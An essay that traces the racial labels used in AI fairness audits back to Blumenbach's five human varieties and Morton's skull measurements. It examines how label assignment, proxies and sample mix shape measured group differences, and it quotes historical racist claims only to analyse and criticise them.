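# Racial categories as ground truth: from Blumenbach and Morton's skulls to the demographic labels in AI fairness audits

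## What a fairness audit needs to know about people

A fairness audit tests whether an AI system's errors or decisions differ between groups of people. Auditors test software that matches faces, scores loan applicants or estimates which defendants will commit another crime, and public agencies increasingly use the results when deciding whether to adopt a system. Each audit needs a record of what the system did and a label that places each person in a group. Labelling people by race is much older than computing. Nineteenth-century naturalists also sorted people into races, compared measurements of each group and drew conclusions from the differences. In craniometry, the measurement of skulls, they measured the volume of the braincase and took it as a sign of intelligence.

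### An invented audit

Suppose an airport gate photographs each traveller and compares the photo with the one in their passport. The software converts both faces into lists of numbers, scores how similar the lists are, and opens the gate if the score reaches a fixed threshold. An auditor sends through 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, all using their own passports. The gate wrongly turns away 100 people in group A (10%) and 200 in group B (20%).

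Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, call this error a false non-match, which occurs when the system fails to connect two images of one person because their score falls below the threshold. Their audit for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million photographs. A disparity is the difference between two groups in an audited quantity, such as an error rate or a price, so the disparity at the gate is ten percentage points.

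An auditor could also divide the rates instead of subtracting them, and report that group B's rate is double. The choice matters when rates are small. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports tests of face searches on the UK's Police National Database. Searches wrongly pointed to someone in 0.04% of cases for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black subjects is less than six percentage points above the rate for white subjects, but more than 130 times as high.

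Systems that make yes-or-no decisions call for related measures. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, computes "demographic parity" as the largest gap between groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction:

max Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − min Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

Ŷ is the system's prediction, A is a person's group, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all groups a. "Equalized odds" also uses the true outcome, and is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate. Whatever the measure, its probabilities are conditional on A, so the auditor has to know each person's group before computing anything.

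The disparity an auditor finds can depend on who assigns people to groups. Suppose a clerk sorted the 2,000 travellers into groups A and B by looking at their portraits, but 100 of the travellers, when asked, disagree with the clerk. Fifty rejected travellers whom the clerk put in B say they belong to A, and fifty accepted travellers whom the clerk put in A say they belong to B. Each group still has 1,000 members, but rejections in A rise from 100 to 150 and rejections in B fall from 200 to 150, so the disparity goes from ten points to zero. The software and every decision at the gate are the same. The example is contrived, since real labelling errors seldom fall so neatly and can hide a disparity as easily as create one, but the auditor cannot tell from the rejection counts which sorting to trust. Tomar accordingly describes demographic information as "part of the measurement itself".

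Real audits have the same gap. The field's best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica accused it of treating Black and white defendants differently. ProPublica, the program's maker and outside researchers all used records from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which list each defendant as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. Jeff Larson of ProPublica told Hanna, Denton and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned those categories (*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, 2019). Police forces may ask the person, copy a state record or judge by eye, and practice varies by place.

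NIST was in a similar position with its police photographs. An annex to its 2019 audit, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, lists the race codes for some 27 million mugshots. The codes follow an FBI standard with five values. Code W covers "Caucasian" people together with Mexicans, Puerto Ricans, Cubans and others of Spanish culture or origin, "regardless of race". About 0.1% of the photographs have one of 17 other, undocumented codes. NIST could not establish whether officers or the people arrested had supplied the entry for sex, and it does not describe how race was recorded.

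### Ground truth

Evaluators use the term ground truth for labels that an evaluation treats as correct without testing them, whatever their quality. The gate audit relies on two such labels for every traveller. One records that both photographs show the same person, which the auditor can check against the passport. The other records the traveller's group, for which the auditor has only the clerk's opinion.

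Errors in either can distort a verdict on fairness. *False Confidence* (2026) is an audit of software that outlines structures of the neck on MRI scans. Experts drew some of its reference outlines, and a model trained on those outlines produced the rest. A new model trained on the same expert outlines matched the machine-made references more closely than it matched expert judgement, which inflated its score by about 8 points on Dice, a standard measure of overlap. The inflated scores also varied less within each group, which can make a small difference between groups look statistically significant. The evidence comes from one institution and one type of model, but scores are likely to be inflated wherever the reference and the system under test share an origin.

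Group labels can gain unearned authority in a similar way. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used software to label the perceived gender and race of people in a very large collection of web images. Its supplementary material contains a warning that such labelling may turn passing human biases into "a seemingly objective ground truth" for later systems. Later users of the file see the categories but not the judgement behind them.

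### Proxies, reliability and validity

A proxy is something measured in place of what one wants to know, and researchers need one when the thing of interest cannot be measured directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, education or occupation. They call the thing of interest a construct, and they argue that many harms blamed on algorithms begin when designers confuse the construct with its proxy.

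Reliability is whether repeated measurement gives the same answer. Even measurements of height contain error, and Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as the true height plus an error term, ĥₙ = h + εₙ. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true value. If they tend in one direction, averaging does not remove the bias. The errors can also depend on the group. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so an auditor who compared the sexes using those figures would overestimate the difference in height.

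A measurement is valid if it captures what it is said to capture. A measure can be reliable and still invalid, and the most common cases are proxies that institutions record carefully. COMPAS, for instance, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Arrest records are stable, but they include false arrests and leave out crimes that led to no arrest. Some US hospital programmes for patients with complex illnesses chose whom to enrol by predicting the cost of their care. Costs can be totalled reliably, but patients with equal needs and unequal access to doctors run up different bills. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, although Black Americans are on average in worse health.

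Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and split it into seven aspects, two of which apply directly to group labels. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. This agreement is good evidence only if the other measures are sound, since two risk scores that both rely on arrests will agree with each other and share the same fault. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not also pick up other constructs. The framework is still used well outside fairness audits. For example, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to AI models that grade other AI models.

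*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents discriminate, using people's names to signal race. Four AI models rated the names, and all four identified the intended race every time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures labellers' agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most possible beyond chance, was 1.00. But the models disagreed about the social status the names implied. One read 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in status, while another, Qwen, read none of them that way. The Hispanic-coded names also failed to separate race from national origin, and the investigators declined to interpret any result for that group as an effect of race. The perfect agreement on race shows that the models picked up the same cue, but it doesn't show what an agent responds to when it treats one name worse than another.

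Jacobs and Wallach focus on whether one instrument gives stable readings over time. They set aside agreement between raters, which they consider less pressing for quantitative models. Rater agreement matters more for demographic labels than for the examples they discuss, because a person looking at a photograph often assigns the label.

Auditors often have nothing better than guessed demographic labels. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, point out that US law at first restricted lenders' collection of demographic data and that France does not collect racial statistics at all. Their subject is gender, though they think many of the arguments may extend to race, which analysts estimate from surnames and addresses. They separate validity from legitimacy. Every software guess about a person's gender is illegitimate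 to some degree, because software has no standing to override that person's own account. The guesses may still add up to a valid measure of some disparities, because much discrimination against women depends on the gender that others perceive. Objections to labelling people and objections to the resulting statistics therefore need separate arguments.

### Four things the word "race" can refer to

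Judging whether a race label is valid requires knowing what it is supposed to capture, and such a label could capture several things. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, Roth lists racial identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race (what people believe others take them to be), phenotype and ancestry, and notes that scholars use "race" for all of them. Four senses cover most of the race labels in datasets.

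Self-declared race is the category a person chooses for themselves, usually from a fixed list on a form. Perceived race is the category other people assign to a person, usually by appearance. Image collections mostly contain perceived race, because the people pictured seldom supplied information about themselves. In *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) regard most demographic annotations in the field as proxies based on annotators' judgements. Phenotype means visible bodily traits, such as skin tone, described without a racial category. Ancestry means who a person is descended from and where those people lived. Hanna and colleagues leave ancestry out of their table of the dimensions of race, because geneticists and sociologists have objected to calling genetic ancestry "race".

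These can differ for the same person. A woman may tick one box on a health survey, and whoever fills in her death certificate may enter another, without either being careless. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people's self-identification differed from their death certificates, their medical records or an interviewer's classification. An audit of a hospital's software would place this woman in one group or the other depending on which record the auditor used. *Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012) reports that most data collection treats self-identification and classification by others as interchangeable. In that study, patterns of inequality looked more complicated when the analysis included both.

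Self-declared race can also differ from ancestry. Under the Brazilian classification, two people of the same descent may legitimately declare different categories. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) built a face-recognition test from videos of Brazilian politicians and labelled each politician with the race or colour they had declared to the electoral authorities. They caution that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what politicians declare.

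Some audits use none of the four. In the NIST audit, only the mugshots came with race codes. For the visa, immigration and border photographs, Grother and colleagues used country of birth, which they considered a reasonable proxy for race in 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. Black faces had the lowest false non-match rates in the mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others in the border photographs. Grother and colleagues attribute the reversal to image quality, which is plausible because the border photographs were much poorer. But the definition of the groups also changed, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. NIST still substitutes birthplace for race. The tables in its *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, are described as showing variation by race, but their columns compare regions of birth.

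Which sense an audit should use depends on the harm under study, as Hanna and colleagues argue.

### Four questions for any racial measurement

The same questions apply to a collection of skulls, a census form and a face dataset:

- Who chose the categories?
- How did each individual come to be in one of them?
- What did the investigators measure?
- What did they infer from the difference between groups?

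At the invented gate, the auditor chose groups A and B, a clerk assigned the travellers to them, and the measurement was a count of wrongful rejections. The figures of 10% and 20% are compatible with several explanations. The software may handle group B's faces badly, perhaps because its training data contained few of them. The camera may underexpose darker skin, which NIST names as a cause of false non-matches. Or someone may conclude that the cause lies in the people in group B themselves. Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the differences they measured.

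Any study that sorts people and compares averages resembles craniometry in outline, even a count of vaccinations by district, so resemblance alone is a weak basis for comparing fairness audits to it. The link would be stronger if the labels in today's audits had inherited craniometry's faults. They might carry over its categories, its practice of not testing how individuals were assigned to them, or its step from a difference between groups to a claim about the nature of their members. Do they inherit any of these?

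## Blumenbach's five human varieties, 1775 to 1795

The five racial categories that became standard in nineteenth-century skull studies came from Johann Friedrich Blumenbach (1752–1840), an anatomist at the University of Göttingen in Germany. He developed them in *On the Natural Variety of Mankind*, his doctoral dissertation of 1775, which had further editions in 1781 and 1795. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus had already sorted people into four groups, American, European, Asian and African, each with its own colour. Most English-speaking readers know Blumenbach's treatise from Thomas Bendyshe's 1865 translation in *The Anthropological Treatises of Blumenbach and Hunter*.

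### One species

Blumenbach wanted to know whether all people belong to one species. Some of his contemporaries believed that Africans or Native Americans were separate species. He thought they found it easier to declare this than to consult anatomists and weigh travellers' reports.

Blumenbach's case for a single human species relied on farm animals. Naturalists agreed that the domestic pig descends from the wild boar, yet pigs vary greatly in colour, hair and skull shape. Spaniards took pigs to the Caribbean island of Cubagua in 1509, and he reported that their descendants grew toes half a span long, while pigs in Cuba grew to more than twice the size of their European ancestors. These changes had taken less than three centuries. He thought human differences were no more surprising, and so gave no reason to suppose several species.

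He called such change "degeneration", meaning departure from an original stock, without the modern sense of decline. He attributed it to climate, diet and way of life, and sometimes to deliberate custom. He thought, for example, that hot sun darkened the skin and that German infants' heads became flat at the back because they slept on their backs. In 1775 he also accepted an ancient Greek claim that a head shape produced by binding could become hereditary after many generations, but by 1795 he left that question open. In the second edition he added a "formative drive", a force that he supposed builds and repairs living bodies and that climate or diet can divert from its usual course.

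Biologists gave up this account of variation long ago, but it shaped Blumenbach's view of the groups. He thought a trait produced by climate could change again in another climate, and in 1775 he called skin colour "an adventitious and easily changeable thing". By 1795 he argued that white skin readily turned brown while dark skin whitened only with difficulty, so the first people had probably been white.

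### From four groups to five

In 1775 Blumenbach divided humans into four varieties, as Linnaeus had, but drew different boundaries. His first variety covered Europe, Asia west of the Ganges and north of the Amur river, and the nearest part of North America. The second covered the rest of Asia and the islands to its south and east, the third Africa, and the fourth the rest of America. He defended the division modestly, as "serviceable to the memory".

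Blumenbach's 1781 edition listed five varieties. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's essay *Geometer of Race* (1997) quotes his reason for the change: he had looked more closely at the peoples of eastern Asia and America and felt "compelled to give up that division". Explorers were also bringing back reports and a few skulls from the Pacific, and he now separated the Pacific peoples from other Asians. He wrote that the new arrangement was "more consonant to nature", a much stronger claim than that it was useful as an aid to memory.

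Blumenbach's names for his five human varieties date from the third edition of *De generis humani varietate nativa*, published in 1795, according to an online bibliography of medical history. Bendyshe's preface mistakenly puts them in the 1781 edition. The third edition was almost a new book, and in it Blumenbach gave each variety a territory, a list of traits and a representative skull.

| Variety | Peoples included | Colour | Form of the skull | Specimen |
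|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | Europeans except the Sami and some Finnish peoples; western Asians as far as the Ob and the Ganges; North Africans | White | Rounded and symmetrical, cheekbones not projecting | A woman from Georgia, in the Caucasus |
| Mongolian | Other Asians except the Malays; the Sami; the Inuit | Yellow | Nearly square, cheekbones projecting outwards | A Tungus reindeer herder from Siberia |
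| Ethiopian | Africans except those of the north | Black | Narrow, jaws projecting forwards | A woman from Guinea |
| American | Native Americans except the Inuit | Copper | Broad but rounded cheeks; often shaped by binding | A Carib chief from St Vincent |
| Malay | Pacific islanders; peoples of the Philippines, the Indonesian islands and the Malay peninsula | Tawny | Moderately narrow, upper jaw slightly prominent | A Tahitian |

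Some of the groupings look odd next to those on a modern demographic form. "Caucasian" included people from Ireland to the Ganges and in Morocco, but not the Sami of northern Scandinavia. Blumenbach allowed that Hindus might form a separate sub-variety, as might the Chinese and Japanese among the Mongolians.

### Sorting skulls by eye

When visitors asked Blumenbach how he could be sure where a skull came from, as they often did, he answered that each one had a number and a file of letters, certificates and, where he could get them, copies of portraits. The Georgian skull, which he received in 1793, had a history of this kind. Richards reports in *The beautiful skulls of Schiller and the Georgian girl* that it belonged to a young woman who was taken prisoner in the Russo-Turkish war of 1787 to 1792 and died in captivity. Blumenbach's skulls were therefore already assigned to a people and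 a place before he considered their shape.

Blumenbach then compared skull shapes without measuring them. The Dutch anatomist Petrus Camper had proposed a numerical test, the facial angle, formed by two lines, one running horizontally through the ear opening and the base of the nose, the other from the forehead to the upper jaw. Blumenbach objected that a profile leaves out breadth. He had a skull from Congo and another from Lithuania with almost the same facial line, though one was narrow and the other square. Two African skulls in his collection had very different facial lines but looked alike from the front. Camper had also shifted the points he drew his lines through.

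Blumenbach concluded that no single scale of measurements could separate the varieties. Instead, he lined up skulls with their cheekbones level and looked at them from above and behind. From there, the Georgian skull's forehead hides its cheekbones and jaws, the Guinean skull's jaws stick out in front, and the Tungus skull's cheekbones stick out at the sides.

A weakness of this method is that nobody can check how typical a specimen is without first agreeing on the type. By 1795 Blumenbach had published descriptions of only thirty skulls, and eleven of those were immature, lacked a jaw or had lost most of their teeth. He knew the danger of relying on so few, and in 1775 had called it "unfair" to judge a whole people "from one or two specimens". He was discussing a drawing of a skull from the Kalmyks, a people of the Russian steppe. The drawing was ugly, but a traveller who had met Kalmyks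 described them as handsome.

Blumenbach wrote of the varieties of mankind in 1775 that "you cannot mark out the limits between them", and he called earlier divisions "[v]ery arbitrary indeed both in number and definition". In 1795 he still counted his own division among "these arbitrary kinds of divisions", though he thought it the best available. He warned that no one or two traits could define a variety, and that even a combination of traits had "innumerable exceptions". He also summarised twelve rival schemes, which ranged from two groups to seven, and invited readers to choose the one they liked best.

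Blumenbach's argument that humans are one species relied partly on the vague boundaries between his five groups. If Africans shaded into Moors and Arabs, and Tartars into Mongols, there was no gap where one species could end and another begin.

### African abilities

In his *Contributions to Natural History*, which first appeared in 1790, Blumenbach addressed the claim that black Africans were a separate and less intelligent kind of human being. He argued that no physical feature was both unique to Africans and common to all of them. Travellers had reported straight hair in parts of West Africa and woolly hair in the Philippines. He thought that people who saw a great difference between Africans and other peoples had compared only the extremes and left out everyone in between.

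Blumenbach gave examples of Black people's intellectual ability. Anton Wilhelm Amo became a doctor of philosophy at Wittenberg in 1734. Benjamin Banneker of Maryland taught himself astronomy from books and calculated almanacs. Blumenbach owned several of these almanacs, as well as poems by Phillis Wheatley of Boston. Thomas Fuller, an enslaved man in Virginia famous for mental arithmetic, took a minute and a half to work out how many seconds a man of seventy years and some months had lived. The people testing him got a different answer because they had forgotten the leap days, as Fuller pointed out.

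Blumenbach concluded that whole provinces of Europe could not easily supply as many good authors and scholars as he had listed among Africans. He blamed the brutality of slave ships and plantations for the lack of affection that masters complained of in the people they enslaved. His list consisted of exceptional people, most of whom had made their names in European pursuits, so it could not show how abilities were distributed in any population. It did counter the claim that Africans lacked the capacity altogether. One awkward inclusion was Jacobus Capitein, whom a slave dealer had bought as a child and who later studied theology at Leiden, where he argued in 1742 that slavery was compatible with Christian freedom.

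### Did the scheme rank people?

Blumenbach placed the Caucasian variety first. He named it after the Caucasus because he thought the region produced the most beautiful people and that humanity had probably begun there. In his scheme, the other varieties diverged from it in two directions, with the Mongolian and the Ethiopian at the extremes. The American came between the Caucasian and the Mongolian, and the Malay between the Caucasian and the Ethiopian.

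Gould read this as a turning point, in which Blumenbach replaced Linnaeus's unranked geographic arrangement with a hierarchy of worth. He pictured the five varieties as a diagram with the Caucasian "at the pinnacle" and two lines descending from it. The American variety already stood halfway along one line, but the other had no midpoint, and Gould argued that Blumenbach added the Malay variety to complete the symmetry. In an interview, Gould (2002) still called Blumenbach the most egalitarian scientist of the late eighteenth century, but said he could not escape his time and so classified by beauty.

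Parts of this reading are weak. Linnaeus's scheme was hardly neutral, since his 1758 edition described Europeans as governed by law and Africans by caprice. The dates also weaken the symmetry argument. Blumenbach had five groups by 1781, but the plate of five skulls came in 1795, so the wish for a balanced figure would have to precede the figure by fourteen years. Gould could reply that scientists are often unaware of what shapes their theories, but he could say that whatever the dates were. The plate also shows the five skulls in a level row, with the Georgian in the middle rather than on a pinnacle.

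Other critics of the hierarchical reading blame the translation. Bendyshe was a vice-president of the Anthropological Society of London, whose founder, James Hunt, maintained that Africans were intellectually inferior to Europeans. His preface quotes at length a French zoologist who credits Blumenbach with giving the Caucasian race "pre-eminence". Errors in the English text also suggest a hierarchy. Bendyshe describes the Mongolian nose as "small, apish", where the Latin is *simus*, "flat". He seems to have confused it with *simius*, "ape". English versions from the first half of the nineteenth century have "flat", and so does another chapter of his own volume. He also used forms of "beautiful" for several Latin words, including some closer to "elegant" and "symmetrical", and omitted the words "although arbitrary" from a sentence about skin colour.

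Bendyshe's English translation, which Gould relied on, therefore makes Blumenbach seem harsher than he is in the Latin. But Blumenbach ranks the varieties by beauty in the Latin too. He calls the Caucasian face the most beautiful "according to our opinion of symmetry" and treats the Georgian skull as the form from which the rest diverge. Richards worked from the original editions for his chapter in a 2018 collection on Blumenbach, edited by Nicolaas Rupke and Gerhard Lauer, and still finds "something of a hierarchy" in the skulls. He concludes, however, that the judgement of beauty implied "very little" about the other races. That seems right, because Blumenbach ranked the varieties by looks and by closeness to a supposed first people, but expressly refused to rank them by intellect.

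Christoph Meiners (1747–1810), who also worked in Göttingen (Niekerk, *Enlightenment Anthropology*), ranked peoples more fully than Blumenbach did. He divided humanity into two stocks, one handsome and white, the other ugly and dark. He placed Celts, Sarmatians (an old name for peoples of eastern Europe) and "oriental nations" in the first, and everyone else in the second. His classification was itself a ranking, since a people's place in it depended on whether he thought them handsome. He considered the handsome stock superior, and Blumenbach opposed him. But both men treated European taste as a fact about the people they described, and a reader who wanted a ranking could find the beginnings of one in Blumenbach too.

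### What later users kept

Bendyshe remarked in 1865 that Blumenbach's classification, "avowedly neither final nor rigidly scientific", still held its place in the latest textbooks of ethnology. Later writers could easily copy its five names and five type skulls and leave out Blumenbach's statements that the limits could not be drawn, that exceptions were innumerable and that a reader might prefer another scheme. Philosophers of race still use the term "Blumenbach partition" for a fivefold division of humanity. Samuel George Morton, the Philadelphia physician who published his skull measurements from 1839, adopted the five groups and, according to Richards, treated them as separate species with inborn traits. He also replaced Blumenbach's comparison by eye with averages, which, as *Codifying a Diagrammatics* puts it, turned human groups into "static numbers in hierarchical tables".

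## Morton and Tiedemann measure skulls, 1836 to 1849

Samuel George Morton ranked Blumenbach's five varieties by the average volume of the braincase, which he called the "internal capacity" and gave in cubic inches. He published the first averages in *Crania Americana* (1839), his large illustrated book on Native American skulls, and a longer table in 1849. Friedrich Tiedemann, an anatomist at Heidelberg, had published a similar study in 1836. His numbers resembled Morton's, but he concluded that Africans and Europeans were equals.

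Morton collected skulls, assigned each to a race, measured them, averaged the measurements by race and treated the averages as evidence about minds. Later scholars have argued mainly over whether his racial views distorted his measurements, but his labels and his choice of skulls could have shifted the averages just as much.

### How the skulls reached Philadelphia

In 1830 Morton wanted to illustrate an anatomy lecture with a skull from each of the five races, but he could not buy or borrow a Mongolian or a Malay one, so he began collecting skulls. His *Catalogue of Skulls of Man and the Inferior Animals* reports that he owned 867 human skulls by November 1849. It gives each one a number and a short entry, usually with the sender's name, the person's sex and an estimated age.

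Most of the people who sent Morton skulls were doctors, soldiers, diplomats and merchants, who took whatever they could get. An army surgeon supplied the skulls of Seminole warriors killed at the battle of Okeechobee in Florida in 1837. William Foster, a merchant's correspondent in Lima, gathered skulls that treasure hunters had left lying on burial mounds near Pisco. Others came from gallows, hospitals and Egyptian tombs. José Rodriguez Cisneros, a doctor in Havana, sent 53 skulls marked "Native African", without giving their people or birthplace. He supplied about two-thirds of the skulls behind Morton's 1849 average for native Africans.

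As a result, the collection was lopsided, with 201 Peruvian skulls and eight from the whole Mongolian race. Morton admitted that it was "very deficient in some divisions of the human family" and had no skulls from the Inuit or from Tierra del Fuego.

### Assigning each skull a race

Morton called Blumenbach's scheme "obviously imperfect" but perhaps the most complete available, and kept its five races. He divided them into 22 "families", such as the Germanic, the Celtic and the Chinese. In his definitions, excerpted in *Samuel George Morton, George Combe* in the online anthology Theories of Race, the Caucasian skull is "large and oval" and the American skull "is small". He therefore included size in his description of a race before he measured any skulls from it.

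For most skulls the label came from the sender or the burial place. A skull from the cemetery at Pachacamac, near Lima, was labeled Peruvian because it was buried there. Where Morton doubted the tribe or nation he added a question mark, as in "Iroquois?", "Cherokee?", "Shawnee?" and dozens of other entries. These entries show uncertainty more openly than many modern datasets do, but his table of averages leaves out the question marks. The largest skull in the table's English row, at 105 cubic inches, is No. 991, which he listed as "English soldier?". The largest in its row for the "barbarous tribes" of America, at 104, is No. 1210, which he listed as "Shawnee?".

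Morton wrote that he had been sent European and African skulls mislabelled as Native American. He thought the mistake understandable because people of different races could be buried in the same cemetery, "but a practised eye can separate them without difficulty". He reported no test of this ability, such as sorting skulls of known origin without seeing their labels, but he used it to overrule people who knew more about the individual than he did. Dr Wilson had dissected the man whose skull became No. 408 and considered him "a full-blood Choctaw". Morton thought that the skull showed African ancestry and entered it as "Choctaw and Negro?". Since he left mixed races out of his averages, a change like this could remove a skull from the American group.

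Some of Morton's label changes shifted his averages. Five skulls from Egypt (Nos. 766 to 770) arrived marked "Arab", but Morton decided that they were "obviously Fellahs", or Egyptian peasants. Three more arrived marked as Jewish, and he classed those as Fellahs too. Eight of the eighteen Fellah skulls with a recorded volume had therefore arrived with a different label. The three Arab skulls in his table average 89 cubic inches, and putting the five back would lower that average to 86. Morton may have been right about all eight, but he gave no reason that a reader could check.

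Morton checked a label more carefully when he had evidence besides the shape of the bone. A doctor in Valparaíso told him that three skulls belonged to chiefs of the Araucanians, an indigenous people of southern Chile, who had died fighting the Chilean army in 1835. Morton noticed shreds of old burial cloth on the skulls and signs of long burial, but he still published the doctor's story in 1839. He later compared the skulls with published drawings of others from an ancient cemetery on the same river and concluded that they came from there. But he also decided that one of the "chiefs" was a woman, partly because the skull was small. Some of the size difference between men's and women's skulls in his collection would therefore result from how he had sorted them.

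Morton sometimes classified a skull by where it came from, even when its shape suggested another group. Two skulls from Madagascar seemed to him closer to "the Hindu type", but he listed them in the Negro race. He wrote that a skull from Pisco "[s]trongly resembles a Malay skull" but classified it as Peruvian. He never set out a rule for when a skull's origin should outweigh its shape.

Morton classified ancient Egyptian skulls almost entirely by eye. He sorted seven skulls from a single burial ground at Memphis by form into four "Pelasgic", two "Egyptian" and one "Negroid", a type he treated as a mixture and left out of his averages. He used "Pelasgic", an old name for the early Greeks, for every skull that conformed "to the highest Caucasian type". In his 1849 table the Pelasgic Egyptians average 88 cubic inches and the other Egyptians 80. Morton presented this as a difference between two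 peoples, but if he tended to see large, high-fronted skulls as the highest Caucasian type, his sorting would have produced a gap even if everyone buried there belonged to one people.

### Seed, then lead shot

Morton's friend J. S. Phillips devised the method for measuring skull volume. They plugged the small holes in the skull with cotton, poured white pepper seed through the large hole at the base, and pressed it down with a finger until no more would go in. They then tipped the seed into a tin cylinder, shook it to settle it, and lowered a rod onto the surface. Marks on the rod gave the volume. They had calibrated the rod beforehand by pouring measured quantities of water into the cylinder, five cubic inches at a time.

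Seed packs unevenly, and the result depends on how hard the measurer presses and shakes. In 1841 Morton began remeasuring skulls with lead shot an eighth of an inch across. He also redid an assistant's measurements himself because he had found errors in them. He wrote that repeated measurements of a 100-cubic-inch skull with shot would differ by less than one cubic inch. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, compared the two methods on 111 American skulls. Shot gave readings 2.2 cubic inches higher on average, but for individual skulls the difference ranged from 10 lower to 12 higher. Seed measurements of individual skulls were therefore unreliable, though such errors partly cancel out in a large group.

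### The averages of 1839 and 1849

Morton's 1839 averages covered 147 American skulls, 52 Caucasian, 29 Ethiopian, 18 Malay and 10 Mongolian. He had borrowed some of them from friends. Caucasians had the largest average, followed by Mongolians, Malays, Americans and Ethiopians. The printed average for Americans was 82 cubic inches, but Mitchell found that Morton had corrected it by hand to 80 in copies of the book.

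*Crania Americana* also ranked the races by mental ability, in an essay that Morton compiled largely from travellers' reports. He wrote that Caucasians easily attained "the highest intellectual endowments", that the American race was "slow in acquiring knowledge", and that the Ethiopian race included "the lowest grade of humanity". George Combe, a Scottish phrenologist who read character from the shape of the head, explicitly linked skull volume to mental ability in an appendix. He argued that knowing the size of the brain and its parts in each race would be "the key" to natural differences in mental ability. *Theories of Race* points out that Morton's own text is mostly description and measurement, and that in one place he argued against judging mental capacity by skull volume. But he invited the appendix and printed it with his results, and his ranking of minds is similar to his ranking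 of skull sizes.

Ten years later, Morton's *Observations on the Size of the Brain in Various Races and Families* reported averages for 623 skulls, all measured with shot and from people aged sixteen or over. The group and family names below are his. "Hottentot" was a colonial name for the Khoikhoi of southern Africa.

| Group | Family | Skulls | Smallest to largest (cubic inches) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
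| Modern Caucasian | Teutonic: Germans | 18 | 70–114 | 90 |
| | Teutonic: English | 5 | 91–105 | 96 |
| | Teutonic: Anglo-Americans | 7 | 82–97 | 90 |
| | Pelasgic: Persians, Armenians, Circassians | 10 | 75–94 | 84 |
| | Celtic: native Irish | 6 | 78–97 | 87 |
| | Indostanic: Bengalis and others | 32 | 67–91 | 80 |
| | Semitic: Arabs | 3 | 84–98 | 89 |
| | Nilotic: Fellahs | 17 | 66–96 | 80 |
| Ancient Caucasian | Pelasgic: "Graeco-Egyptians" | 18 | 74–97 | 88 |
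| | Nilotic: Egyptians | 55 | 68–96 | 80 |
| Mongolian | Chinese | 6 | 70–91 | 82 |
| Malay | Malayan | 20 | 68–97 | 86 |
| | Polynesian | 3 | 82–84 | 83 |
| American | Toltecan: Peruvians | 155 | 58–101 | 75 |
| | Toltecan: Mexicans | 22 | 67–92 | 79 |
| | "Barbarous tribes" | 161 | 70–104 | 84 |
| Negro | Native African | 62 | 65–99 | 83 |
| | American-born | 12 | 73–89 | 82 |
| | Hottentot | 3 | 68–83 | 75 |
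| | Australian | 8 | 63–83 | 75 |

Morton also printed combined averages of 92 for the Teutonic family, 85 for Malays, 79 for Americans and 83 for the Negro group, but he calculated them inconsistently. The Teutonic 92 is the plain average of the three rows, which gives five English skulls as much weight as eighteen German ones. Counting every skull equally gives 91. The Negro group's 83 fits the native Africans and American-born together, but the average over all four families would be 82.

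The Chinese row of Morton's table has six skulls, the largest measuring 91 cubic inches. But the *Catalogue* lists a seventh, No. 1336, which measured 98 and came from a man hanged at Singapore for piracy. Morton thought it one of the most beautiful skulls he had seen from any nation, yet he left it out of the table without saying why. Including it would raise the Chinese average from 82 to 84.

### What the mix of skulls does to an average

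The table has no average for Caucasians as a whole. Morton explained that Hindu, Egyptian and Fellah skulls greatly outnumbered the Germanic, Pelasgic and Celtic ones. The modern Caucasian group shows how much the mix matters. Multiplying each family's mean by its number of skulls, adding the results and dividing by the 98 skulls gives:

(18×90 + 5×96 + 7×90 + 10×84 + 6×87 + 32×80 + 3×89 + 17×80) ÷ 98 = 8,279 ÷ 98 = 84.5 cubic inches

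Leaving out the 32 "Indostanic" skulls raises the average by about two cubic inches, to 5,719 ÷ 66 = 86.7, without changing any skull's measurement. The increase is as large as the average difference between measuring with seed and with shot.

Morton was right to withhold this average, but he did not apply the same caution to Native Americans. Peruvians, whose mean was 75, made up 155 of the 338 American skulls, largely because Foster and others could collect at Pisco and Pachacamac. Without them, the American average would be 83 instead of the 79 he printed. That would equal his figure for the Negro group and exceed his Chinese average.

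Morton estimated what a fair comparison of Caucasians and Africans would show. He reasoned that the Negro group would need to include as large a share of "small-brained people", his phrase for Hottentots, Bushmen and Australians, as the Caucasian group had of Hindus, Egyptians and Fellahs. On that basis he expected an average skull capacity of about 87 cubic inches for Caucasians and at most 78, "perhaps even" 75, for the Negro group, a gap of at least nine.

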